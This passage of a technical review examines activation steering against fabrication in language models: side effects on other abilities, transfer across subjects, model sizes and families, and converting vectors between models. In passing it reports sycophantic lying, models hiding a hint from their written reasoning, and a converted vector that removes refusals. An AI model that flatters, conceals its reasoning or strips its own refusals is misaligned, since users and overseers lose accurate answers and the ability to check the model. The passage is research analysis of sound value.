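and found values of about 0.4 for steering vectors on three tasks. A vector of length 10 with this overlap moves the activation by 4 units along the shared directions. For comparison, in Llama-2-7B they studied a set of 32 shared directions, out of 4,096. A random vector would have an overlap of only about 0.09 with a set of that size.

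But a steering vector with this overlap won't necessarily cause a large loss, because adding a vector is much less drastic than removing the shared part. On a set of maths problems, Shao and colleagues repaired the damage from removal by restoring the missing part of the activation, and a part copied from a different question worked about as well as the original. This suggests that the shared part is mostly a background condition that later layers depend on, not the answer to a particular question. Removing it completely puts the activation far outside its usual range, whereas adding a small vector may keep it within that range.

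The amount of damage also depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose they rely on a reading r·h to solve arithmetic problems. Adding αv changes this reading by

α(r·v) = α × ||r|| × ||v|| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between r and v. Cos θ measures how far the two directions overlap, but the strength of the push and the sensitivity of the reading matter just as much. So does the lead that the correct answer had before the push. A shift in its favour may do no harm or even help.

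Steering behaviour A can also affect behaviour B more or less than steering B affects A. Suppose their steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have an overlap of 0.6. Suppose also that later layers use the first number in the activation for A and the second for B. Adding v_B then changes the number used for A by 0.6, but adding v_A doesn't change the number used for B. The overlap doesn't show this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

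Raj found that overlap was a poor guide to how steering one behaviour would affect another. Across 1,176 such measurements, the sign of the overlap gave some indication of whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease (a rank correlation of 0.29), but the size of the overlap was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04). Depth mattered more. At the same relative steering strength, effects were about two to six times as large around 42% of the way through the model as at the other depths tested. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about overlap between whole subspaces. According to Huang's summary, a large overlap doesn't determine how strongly two behaviours interact or whether the interaction is equal in both directions.

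One obvious remedy, removing the shared part from the steering vector, had mixed results. Shao and colleagues found that it made steering about 19% weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 56% stronger on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a review is positive. The shared part seems to help produce the intended effect in some cases and interfere with it in others.

Fabrication and the refusal of dangerous requests may also share directions, since scaling the H-Neurons changed both over-compliance with false premises and compliance with harmful requests. Huang cites *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucination mitigation and safety, as part of the evidence that related behaviours need to be checked separately. Improving one behaviour may weaken another, and a fixed vector leaves little room to correct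 this.

### Tests for a claim of no capability loss

The evidence doesn't show that steering generally leaves other abilities intact. Some edits do little damage on the tests their designers chose, and gates that apply an edit only when needed can reduce the damage further. But Goyal and Daumé's results with distractors and Raj's with GSM8K show that an edit can pass one set of tests and fail badly on another.

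Total scores can also hide damage. Huang recommends counting separately the wrong answers that an edit repairs and the correct answers that it breaks. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an edit repairs 50 answers and breaks 50 others. Accuracy stays at 60%, but one in twelve of the previously correct answers is now wrong. With that count included, a claim of no capability loss should pass at least six tests:

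1. Several strengths. Developers should measure fabrication and other abilities at the same strengths, so that they can't report the benefit of a strong push alongside the side effects of a weak one. They should choose the final strength on one set of questions and test it on another. The second set has to be large: if a harmless edit changes 4% of answers, it takes about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below one point.

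2. Matched coverage. If the steered model declines more questions, developers can have the unsteered model decline its least confident answers until both answer the same share. The steered model should then make fewer errors. Some of the questions should require answers in the model's own words.

3. Random directions. The comparison should include random vectors of the same length and others that change the output probabilities by the same amount. Developers need to measure damage to other abilities as well as the fall in fabrication. If random pushes cause the same losses, the size of the edit is probably to blame, and a smaller or gated push may help.

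4. Long text. Tests should include replies of several pages and conversations of at least ten turns, with counts of repeated sentences, replies that never end and correct claims that disappear. It also matters that the measurements come from text the model is writing. For 32 contrastive steering vectors, Shao and colleagues found that rankings based on activations at the end of the prompt had a correlation of −0.37 with how useful the vectors were in later generation, compared with 0.70 for rankings based on activations during writing.

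5. Nearby behaviours. The abilities most at risk are those close to the one being steered. For fabrication, these include giving correct answers about obscure subjects, inventing characters when a user asks for fiction, correcting a false premise and refusing dangerous requests.

6. Misleading context. The same questions should appear with no document, a correct one, an outdated one and one about something else. In the harbour case, a model that has the port's current staff page should answer "Okello". With only the old article, it should say that Dunne held the post at the time and that this may have changed. An article about a neighbouring port shouldn't affect its answer at all.

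## Whether the effect carries over to other subjects

The fifth premise in the case for steering is that the result transfers. For transfer between subjects, this means two things. The first is that a probe built from trivia questions can also detect wrong answers in another subject, such as law. The second is that an edit built from trivia questions also makes the model fabricate less in that subject. A fixed vector relies only on the second, but a gated method relies on both.

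### Detection across six subjects

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether H-Neurons can detect errors outside the subject used to find them. They gave five open chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights 1,000 questions on each of six subjects. For every model and subject, they trained a sparse classifier on the neurons' contributions, much as Gao and colleagues had done, and ran it on all six subjects. The last two columns of the table show AUROC, averaged over the five models.

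| Subject (test) | What the model has to do | Same subject | Other five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Answer in its own words | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | Pick a court's ruling from five | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance (FinancialPhraseBank) | Label a sentence's tone, with three options | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | Pick one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.584 |
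| Morality (ETHICS) | Make a two-way moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code (Devign) | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.507 |

AUROC averaged 0.783 on the subject a classifier had trained on and 0.563 on the others, and the gap was at least 0.16 in every model. An AUROC of 0.563 means that, given one wrong and one right answer from a new subject, a classifier would rank the wrong one as more suspect about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers trained on code barely worked even on code, but excluding that subject leaves a similar gap, with averages of about 0.82 and 0.59.

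Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. They suggest that a model may store facts about different subjects in different places, or use different circuits to reason about them. If so, anyone who wants to detect fabrication in a new subject has to collect labelled answers and train a new classifier.

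### Wrong answers that are not fabrications

Differences between the tests could explain the results at least as well. TriviaQA is the only one of the six in which the model has to produce a fact itself. In the other five it chooses from fixed options, so it can answer wrongly without inventing anything. For example, it might label a neutral sentence about a company's profits as positive, or miss a security flaw. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier for invented facts to detect these errors, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether it would detect an invented court case.

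Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUROC of 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi think this is because both subjects need structured logical reasoning. But the law and science tests are also the only two that ask the model to choose from a list of written answers, so the classifiers may have learned something about multiple-choice errors.

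Changing the form of the answer can also change which neurons the method selects. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked the models to think step by step before answering the same questions, the number of neurons selected for Nemotron-4B on TriviaQA fell from 131 to 55, while for Phi-3.5 it rose from 71 to 171. So if the method selects different neurons for different subjects, that doesn't necessarily mean each subject has its own mechanism.

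Some classifiers did much worse than chance. In Nemotron-4B, the one trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it usually scored right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons have opposite roles in the two subjects. A simpler possibility is that the classifier had learned to recognise one of the two answers. If a model says "yes" too often on one test, most of its errors are "yes" answers, and a classifier can predict errors by detecting "yes". On a test where most errors are "no" answers, the same classifier would tend to score right answers as more suspicious.

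The samples were also small, with 26 to 264 answers per comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier trained on trivia did better on moral judgements (0.876) than the one trained on moral judgements (0.805), but that test had only 26 answers. The large average gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores for particular pairs of subjects are unreliable.

### Detection when the task stays the same

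A fairer test would change the subject but keep the type of question. The closest evidence comes from the short factual questions in TriviaQA, NQ-Open and the biomedical test BioASQ, where H-Neuron classifiers transferred better than in the six-subject study. When Cavus and colleagues re-examined these classifiers, AUROC for Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.83 on the question set the classifier was trained on and 0.73 on the other two. This drop of 0.10 is less than half the drop in the six-subject study.

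The classifier trained on TriviaQA did well on BioASQ, but the one trained on BioASQ scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA, even though it was almost perfect on BioASQ itself. When a classifier's training examples are easy to separate, it may rely on a cue specific to those examples and learn less that is useful on other datasets.

These averages also make detection look more useful than it is. AUROC measures only whether wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. A gate also needs a threshold, and the threshold may not transfer. The NQ-Open classifier ranked BioASQ answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its threshold was in the wrong place for them. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was therefore 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

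*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a similar problem with faithfulness probes, which use a second model's activations as it processes an answer to predict whether a supplied document supports that answer. Probes trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on the question-answering part of another collection, HaluEval. They scored lower on dialogue and summaries, and the default threshold fit less well than it had on RAGTruth.

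Transfer isn't guaranteed even when the training and test sets both consist of questions and answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two question sets and tested them on a third. Neither an ordinary probe nor the paper's more elaborate version transferred robustly, probably because the sets differed in answer format and type of error.

### Whether a common signal exists anyway

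Two subjects can have a signal in common even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other, because the probe may use something specific to its own subject instead of a more general signal that would have worked nearly as well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also collected cases of sycophantic lying, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science or maths question after a supposed expert stated a different one.

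Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. But a single probe trained on everything together did about as well on each kind as a probe trained only on that kind. So a general direction existed, but training on one kind of example didn't find it. Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier on a single subject, so their results don't rule out a general signal either.

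The choice of layer can also affect transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. Accuracy on the original subject is therefore a poor guide to which layer's probe will transfer.

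Ying and colleagues could explain almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with one measure of similarity between two probes:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ describes how the activations vary across the test examples. Ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores Σ, explained only 56%. The formula's better performance is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If probe B is accurate on its own subject and probe A gives nearly the same scores there, A must be accurate there too. The measure also requires a probe for the new subject, and a developer who has the labelled answers to train one can use them to test the old probe directly.

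### What poor transfer does to a gate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them fabricated and 800 right. A gate withholds 80% of the fabrications and 10% of the right answers. That leaves 40 fabrications and 720 right answers, so the model answers 76% of the questions and 5.3% of those answers are wrong.

Suppose the subject changes and the gate withholds only 40% of the fabrications but 30% of the right answers. This leaves 120 fabrications and 560 right answers, so coverage falls to 68% and the error rate rises to 17.6%. Withholding answers at random would have left the error rate at 20%, so the gate withholds almost a third of the answers to lower the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

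These rates are plausible. If the gate's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the first pair of rates corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 and the second to about 0.58. The average AUROC across subjects in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment was slightly below 0.58.

The error rate can rise even if the detector works as well as before. In general,

error rate = f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a))

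where f is the share of answers that are fabrications, d is the share of fabrications the gate withholds, and a is the share of right answers it withholds. The table adds two cases to the ones above. In one, the model simply knows less about the new subject, so f doubles to 40%. In the other, the gate ranks answers as well as it did originally, but every score is one standard deviation lower and the threshold hasn't moved.

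| | Fabrications withheld | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original subject | 80% | 10% | 76% | 5.3% |
| Weaker detector | 40% | 30% | 68% | 17.6% |
| Twice as many fabrications | 80% | 10% | 62% | 12.9% |
| All scores lower | 44% | 1% | 90% | 12.5% |

If only the threshold is wrong for the new subject, a developer can reset it with a modest number of labelled answers from that subject. If fabrications are more common, a stricter threshold reduces the error rate but also withholds more right answers. If the detector is weaker on the new subject, no threshold helps much, because the scores contain little information about which answers are wrong. A developer therefore needs at least some labelled answers from any new subject, if only to find out which of these problems applies.

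### Whether control transfers

Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to use the neurons for control in three of the models, multiplying the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 and asking 200 new questions per subject. Removing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points in the subject used to find them and by 0.01 points in the others. None of the changes was statistically significant. Based on the published p-value, an average effect above about 0.6 points in the original subject seems unlikely.

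This experiment can't show whether control transfers, because the edit had no measurable effect to transfer. Five of the six tests also gave the model no option to abstain, and replacing a false answer with an abstention is one of the main ways an edit could help. The null result is still a useful warning that neurons that predict errors may not control them, since these neurons predicted errors well in most of the subjects used to find them.

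Steering vectors have stronger effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that these effects can be unreliable even within one dataset. They used contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat to steer 40 behaviours. Most were attitudes, such as a desire for power, but one was answering TruthfulQA questions truthfully. Each prompt offered two options, and they measured how much the model's preference for the intended option grew as they increased the steering strength.

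The effect of steering varied greatly between prompts. For several behaviours, it moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts. Part of the reason was the order of the options. Many vectors worked better when the intended option was in one particular position, even though the training examples had it equally often in positions A and B.

When a steering vector's effect varies between prompts, its average effect on one subject may not carry over to another. Suppose a vector moves 60% of prompts one unit in the right direction and 40% one unit in the wrong direction. The average effect is +0.2, which looks like a modest success. If a new subject contains the same two types of prompt in the opposite proportions, the average becomes −0.2, even though the vector affects each type as before.

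Tan and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, for example by telling the model to always respond untruthfully, but didn't test new subjects. Vectors that worked well under the original instructions usually worked under the new ones too (a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but they were weaker on average. They tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a drawback for steering, because developers usually want to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

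The best evidence that control of truthfulness transfers comes from Cheng and colleagues' backtracking method. They built probes and vectors from TruthfulQA and used them unchanged on ordinary factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows the probability LLaMA2-7B-chat assigned to the correct answers as a share of the total it assigned to all the listed answers.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
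|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.54% | 61.22% |
| ITI | 56.50% | 66.49% |
| Backtracking method | 59.25% | 67.55% |

Both steering methods helped on both tests. ITI, which has no gate, produced most of the improvement, so the vectors themselves seem to have transferred. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent general features of real-world truth and aren't specific to one domain, but one model and two sets of general-knowledge questions are too little evidence for that. The tests also supplied the candidate answers, so they show that steering made the model favour true answers over false ones, but not that it invented fewer facts when writing its own answers.

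A vector can also transfer well to other subjects but control something other than fabrication. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) built a vector for stated confidence, which is the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is that it can answer correctly. They used 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence about the same maths problems, then subtracted the average activation at low confidence from the average at high confidence. The table shows how this vector affected the models' stated confidence on TriviaQA.

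| Model | Strongest push down | Unsteered | Strongest push up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 24.2% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 41.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 59.2% | 64.3% |

The results on MMLU and TruthfulQA were similar, with large shifts in Llama and Mistral and small ones in Qwen. So a direction found in mathematics carries over to general knowledge. But Miao and Ungar found that in Qwen, the direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to the direction that predicts whether the model will be right. Steering the model to state less confidence on every question doesn't make any answer more accurate or help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

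Stated confidence is more useful if it varies with accuracy, so Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the chance of a right answer to each question and chose the steering strength to match. This reduced the average gap between Llama's stated confidence and its accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. That result is for maths problems, the subject of the original vector, so it doesn't show that the method carries over to other subjects. They also had to ask for the confidence rating separately from the answer, because when the model gave both at once, stronger steering of its confidence made its answers less accurate.

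Ying and colleagues compared specific directions, which they found in particular datasets, with a general direction, which they found by training on all the datasets together. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with each direction on the same 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

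The specific directions raised this number by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are very small. If the odds were 2 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, the specific directions would raise them to about 2.1 to 1 and the general direction would lower them to about 1.9 to 1. Steering did almost nothing when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so it mostly strengthened preferences that were already correct.

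Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. Suppose one number in the activation affects which facts later layers produce, and another affects whether the model agrees with the user. A probe that adds the two numbers can detect both false facts and flattery. But steering along their sum changes both numbers, even when the user has expressed no opinion. Training on more subjects can therefore improve a detector while making the matching steering vector worse. A developer who wants to reduce fabrication about law may need a vector built from legal questions, even if a general probe already detects the errors.

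## Whether the effect carries over to larger and different models

A developer can carry a steering method over to another model by repeating the procedure, which means recording the new model's activations, computing a new vector from them and choosing a new strength. The developer can also reuse the original vector, but it has to be converted first because the two models' activations differ. Repeating the procedure can work on every model even if no vector transfers between them.

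### Why size could help or hinder

Steering could be easier in larger models if they represent facts and uncertainty more cleanly. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it almost always labeled true statements false and false ones true in the 13B model, but not in the 70B model. Larger models have also stored more facts for steering to bring out.

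Steering could be harder if several components contribute to the same wrong answer. Suppose the score for starting an invented name is 3 units above the score for "I don't know". If one attention head supplies the whole lead, switching off that head removes it. If five heads supply 0.6 each, switching off one leaves a lead of 2.4, and later layers may restore some of the lost 0.6.

Larger models usually also have more layers after the edit. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that contrastive activation addition changed refusals less in larger models, and suggests that later computation drowns out the vector. It relates the peak effect y to the number of weights in billions, x:

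y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives 0.21 for 7 billion weights, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. But it has three adjustable constants and the study had only three models, so a good fit is weak evidence for a law.

A large model may also recover from an edit as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the prompt, such as body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", then gave a better answer. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, did this less than 1% of the time. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. The 70B model also had about 47 layers left after the edit, compared with about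 13 in the 8B Llama model.

This kind of recovery may matter less for fabrication. When the researchers gave an unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. The restarts therefore seem to be largely a reaction to plainly off-topic text, which steering towards truth wouldn't normally produce.

### Repeating a recipe across model families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Only DoLa, which was tested on ten models, aims at truthfulness. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones on TruthfulQA, and what share of the probability it gave to true answers.

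| Model | Prefers the true answer | Probability on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 40% → 40% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 54% → 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 56% → 56% |
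| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

DoLa improved the first score in two models and lowered it in three, even though Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model its highest score. None of the three largest models improved. Pythia got worse on FACTOR, a second test of factuality, so only the original LLaMA clearly improved on both tests. Chuang and colleagues had reported their results on that same family.

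The likely reason is that DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities through the layers and found that true and false answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one reveals little about which is true.

DoLa doesn't add a vector, so its failure is only indirect evidence about steering vectors. The other two methods insert vectors meant to replace worked examples in tasks such as translating a word or naming a capital. With the best settings, the first method recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in 52% of model-task combinations, and the second did so in 35%. The second method worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, so size was not an obvious obstacle.

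A method for steering models to abstain has carried over better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had three models answer 4,000 PopQA questions six times each. They built an "unknown" vector for each model from the difference between questions it never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once. For the questions a model never got right, they called an error uncertain if at most two of five further attempts repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table shows how much steering increased the abstention rate, in percentage points.

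| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Random vectors with the same side effect on ordinary text added only 7, 9 and 1 points on uncertain errors. In Gemma, steering turned about 70 of 904 uncertain and confident errors into abstentions and lost five of 644 correct answers, so the gain outweighed the loss but was small. The decline from Llama to Gemma isn't evidence that size hinders steering, because the three models come from different families and the push was 10% of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen but only 1% in Gemma, whose activations are much longer.

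### Larger versions of the same model

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) covers four sizes of the original LLaMA. The method uses several truthfulness vectors and steers more strongly when a probe rates the activation as less truthful. Each model had worked examples in its prompt in both the steered and unsteered runs. Selective error is calculated as for ITI.

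| LLaMA on TruthfulQA | True | Combined score | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2% → 54.2% | 39.5% → 46.6% | 62% → 53% |
| 13B | 51.3% → 67.0% | 43.4% → 46.0% | 58% → 48% |
| 33B | 52.0% → 65.2% | 42.8% → 49.6% | 58% → 46% |
| 65B | 58.1% → 72.3% | 48.8% → 50.4% | 50% → 40% |

Steering reduced selective error by 9 to 13 points at every model size. The combined score rose by 7.1 points at 7B but only 1.6 at 65B, because steering made the 65B model decline many more questions. *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports a more severe form of the same problem without worked examples, where "I have no comment" became so common in larger models that steering did not scale well beyond 7B.

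The automatic judge may also overestimate the gains. For the 7B model without worked examples, the share of replies rated true rose from 24.0% to 58.0% according to the automatic judge, but from 23.4% to 47.9% according to human raters.

Results for other behaviours are mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo on a score that combines steering success with the coherence and variety of the text. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 set-ups and the larger in 2.

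Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found the opposite in a study of honest reasoning. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong option, and steered models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 4B, steering hardly changed the share of replies that mentioned the professor on any of three tests. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised that share by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

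The steering was meant to make models open about the hint, not more factually accurate. On MMLU, the test where steering had its largest effect, the 12B model's accuracy fell by 7 points. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method of choosing the layer for each model and test was weak. They tried the same absolute strengths on every model, so the steering may have been stronger relative to some models' activations than to others'.

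### How large the tested models are

Steering can still change the behaviour of models with about 70 billion weights. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports significant effects of concept steering in all five of its models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The effect was 22.9 on the paper's scale for Gemma-2-27B and between 4.5 and 7.1 for the others, so differences between models outweighed any visible trend with size. Herbster and colleagues also used steering to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest about a mistake described in its prompt.

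Accuracy gains at this size are small. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering raised the accuracy of a compressed Llama-3.3-70B from 89.5% to 90.7% on BoolQ and from 78.1% to 80.0% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Neither test measures how often a model invents facts.

The evidence on fabrication and truthfulness comes mostly from smaller models:

| Method | Model sizes | What the tests measured |
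|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention | 7B | True and informative replies |
| Steering with backtracking | 7B | True and informative replies |
| FineSteer | 7B and 8B | True replies |
| Gated steering for hospital records | 4B and 12B | Resistance to a user's false claims |
| "Unknown" vectors | 8B to 12B | Abstention in place of errors |
| Features as Rewards | 12B | Unsupported claims in long answers |
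| Preventative steering | 7B to 14B | Hallucination after fine-tuning |
| USteer | 1B to 32B | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
| Removal of citation neurons | 32B | Correct parts of references |
| Adaptive Activation Steering | 7B to 65B | True and informative replies |
| H-Neurons | 4B to 70B | Mainly over-compliance |

Only the last two rows cover models with more than 32 billion weights. The 65B result comes from a model released in 2023. The H-Neuron experiments measured fabrication only indirectly, and scaling the neurons had somewhat less effect in larger models. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also hosts a version of Llama 2 Chat 70B with ITI built in, but the model's description includes no scores.

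OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the models in the table can't be compared exactly in size with systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of the gap, with 671 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as the largest model in the table, although it uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The activation determines which feed-forward blocks the model uses, so a steering vector could also change that selection. Results from a 7B model that uses all its weights for every token are therefore weak evidence about such a system.

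### Reusing a vector

A developer cannot directly apply a vector from a small model to a large one if the two models represent each token with a different number of values. The 2B version of Gemma 2, for example, uses 2,304 numbers per token, and the 9B version uses 3,584. Even when the lengths match, a given position can have a different role in each model, because every model develops its own representation during training.

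One can get around this by running models A and B on the same ordinary text and fitting a formula that predicts B's activation from A's:

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b

Here M is a table of learned numbers and b is a fixed offset. Adding a vector v to A's activation h_A changes the prediction by Mv, which is the converted vector. The offset b doesn't affect this change because it is the same before and after.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used such a formula to convert vectors from Gemma 2 2B for use in Gemma 2 9B. A converted vector for removing refusals worked about as well as one built in the 9B model, though they averaged only 15 replies at each strength. They also added b to the converted vector, which, by the argument above, shifts every vector by the same unnecessary amount. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*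 (2025) reports that vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 could steer the 8B version. Bello and colleagues leave open whether conversion works for much larger models or across model families.

Sadeghi and Becker tested conversion between model families, in both directions for each pair of their three models. Converted truthfulness and sentiment vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Converted "unknown" vectors, which are closer to what a developer would need against fabrication, kept 30% to 79%. Detection carried over better than steering, as it did in transfer between subjects. Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance for truthfulness and sentiment, and 89% to 96% for "unknown".

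Some of the loss may come from the conversion, because the formula predicted activations less well for the truthfulness and sentiment texts than for ordinary text (R² of 0.13 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.70). The three models are similar in size, so these results don't show whether a vector from an 8B model would work in a model many times larger.

When a developer has access to the new model's activations, building a new vector is usually safer than converting the old one. Sadeghi and Becker found only moderate overlap between the questions that each model couldn't answer, so a developer needs the new model's own answers even to check a converted vector. Those answers are also most of what the developer needs to build a new vector.

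### Why fewer fabrications in larger models are not evidence for steering

On HalluHard, each company's more capable models hallucinated less than its weaker ones, without steering. A large steered model may therefore fabricate less than a small steered one simply because it knows more or is better at declining to answer. In the LLaMA results above, the unsteered 65B model gave more true replies (58.1%) than the steered 7B model (54.2%).

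The benefit of steering is how much it reduces a model's error rate at the same coverage. Suppose steering reduces a small model's error rate from 40% to 30% and a large model's from 20% to 18%. The large model is more reliable with or without steering, but steering helps the small one more, both in percentage points (10 compared with 2) and as a share of the original errors (a quarter compared with a tenth).

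Other models may also make a different mix of errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the "unknown" vector turned 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions but only 5% of confident ones. At those rates, steering would remove about 36% of a model's errors if four fifths of them were uncertain, but only about 13% if four fifths were confident. A larger model that has learned to decline when it is unsure could be left mostly with confident errors, and the same method would then remove a much smaller share of them.
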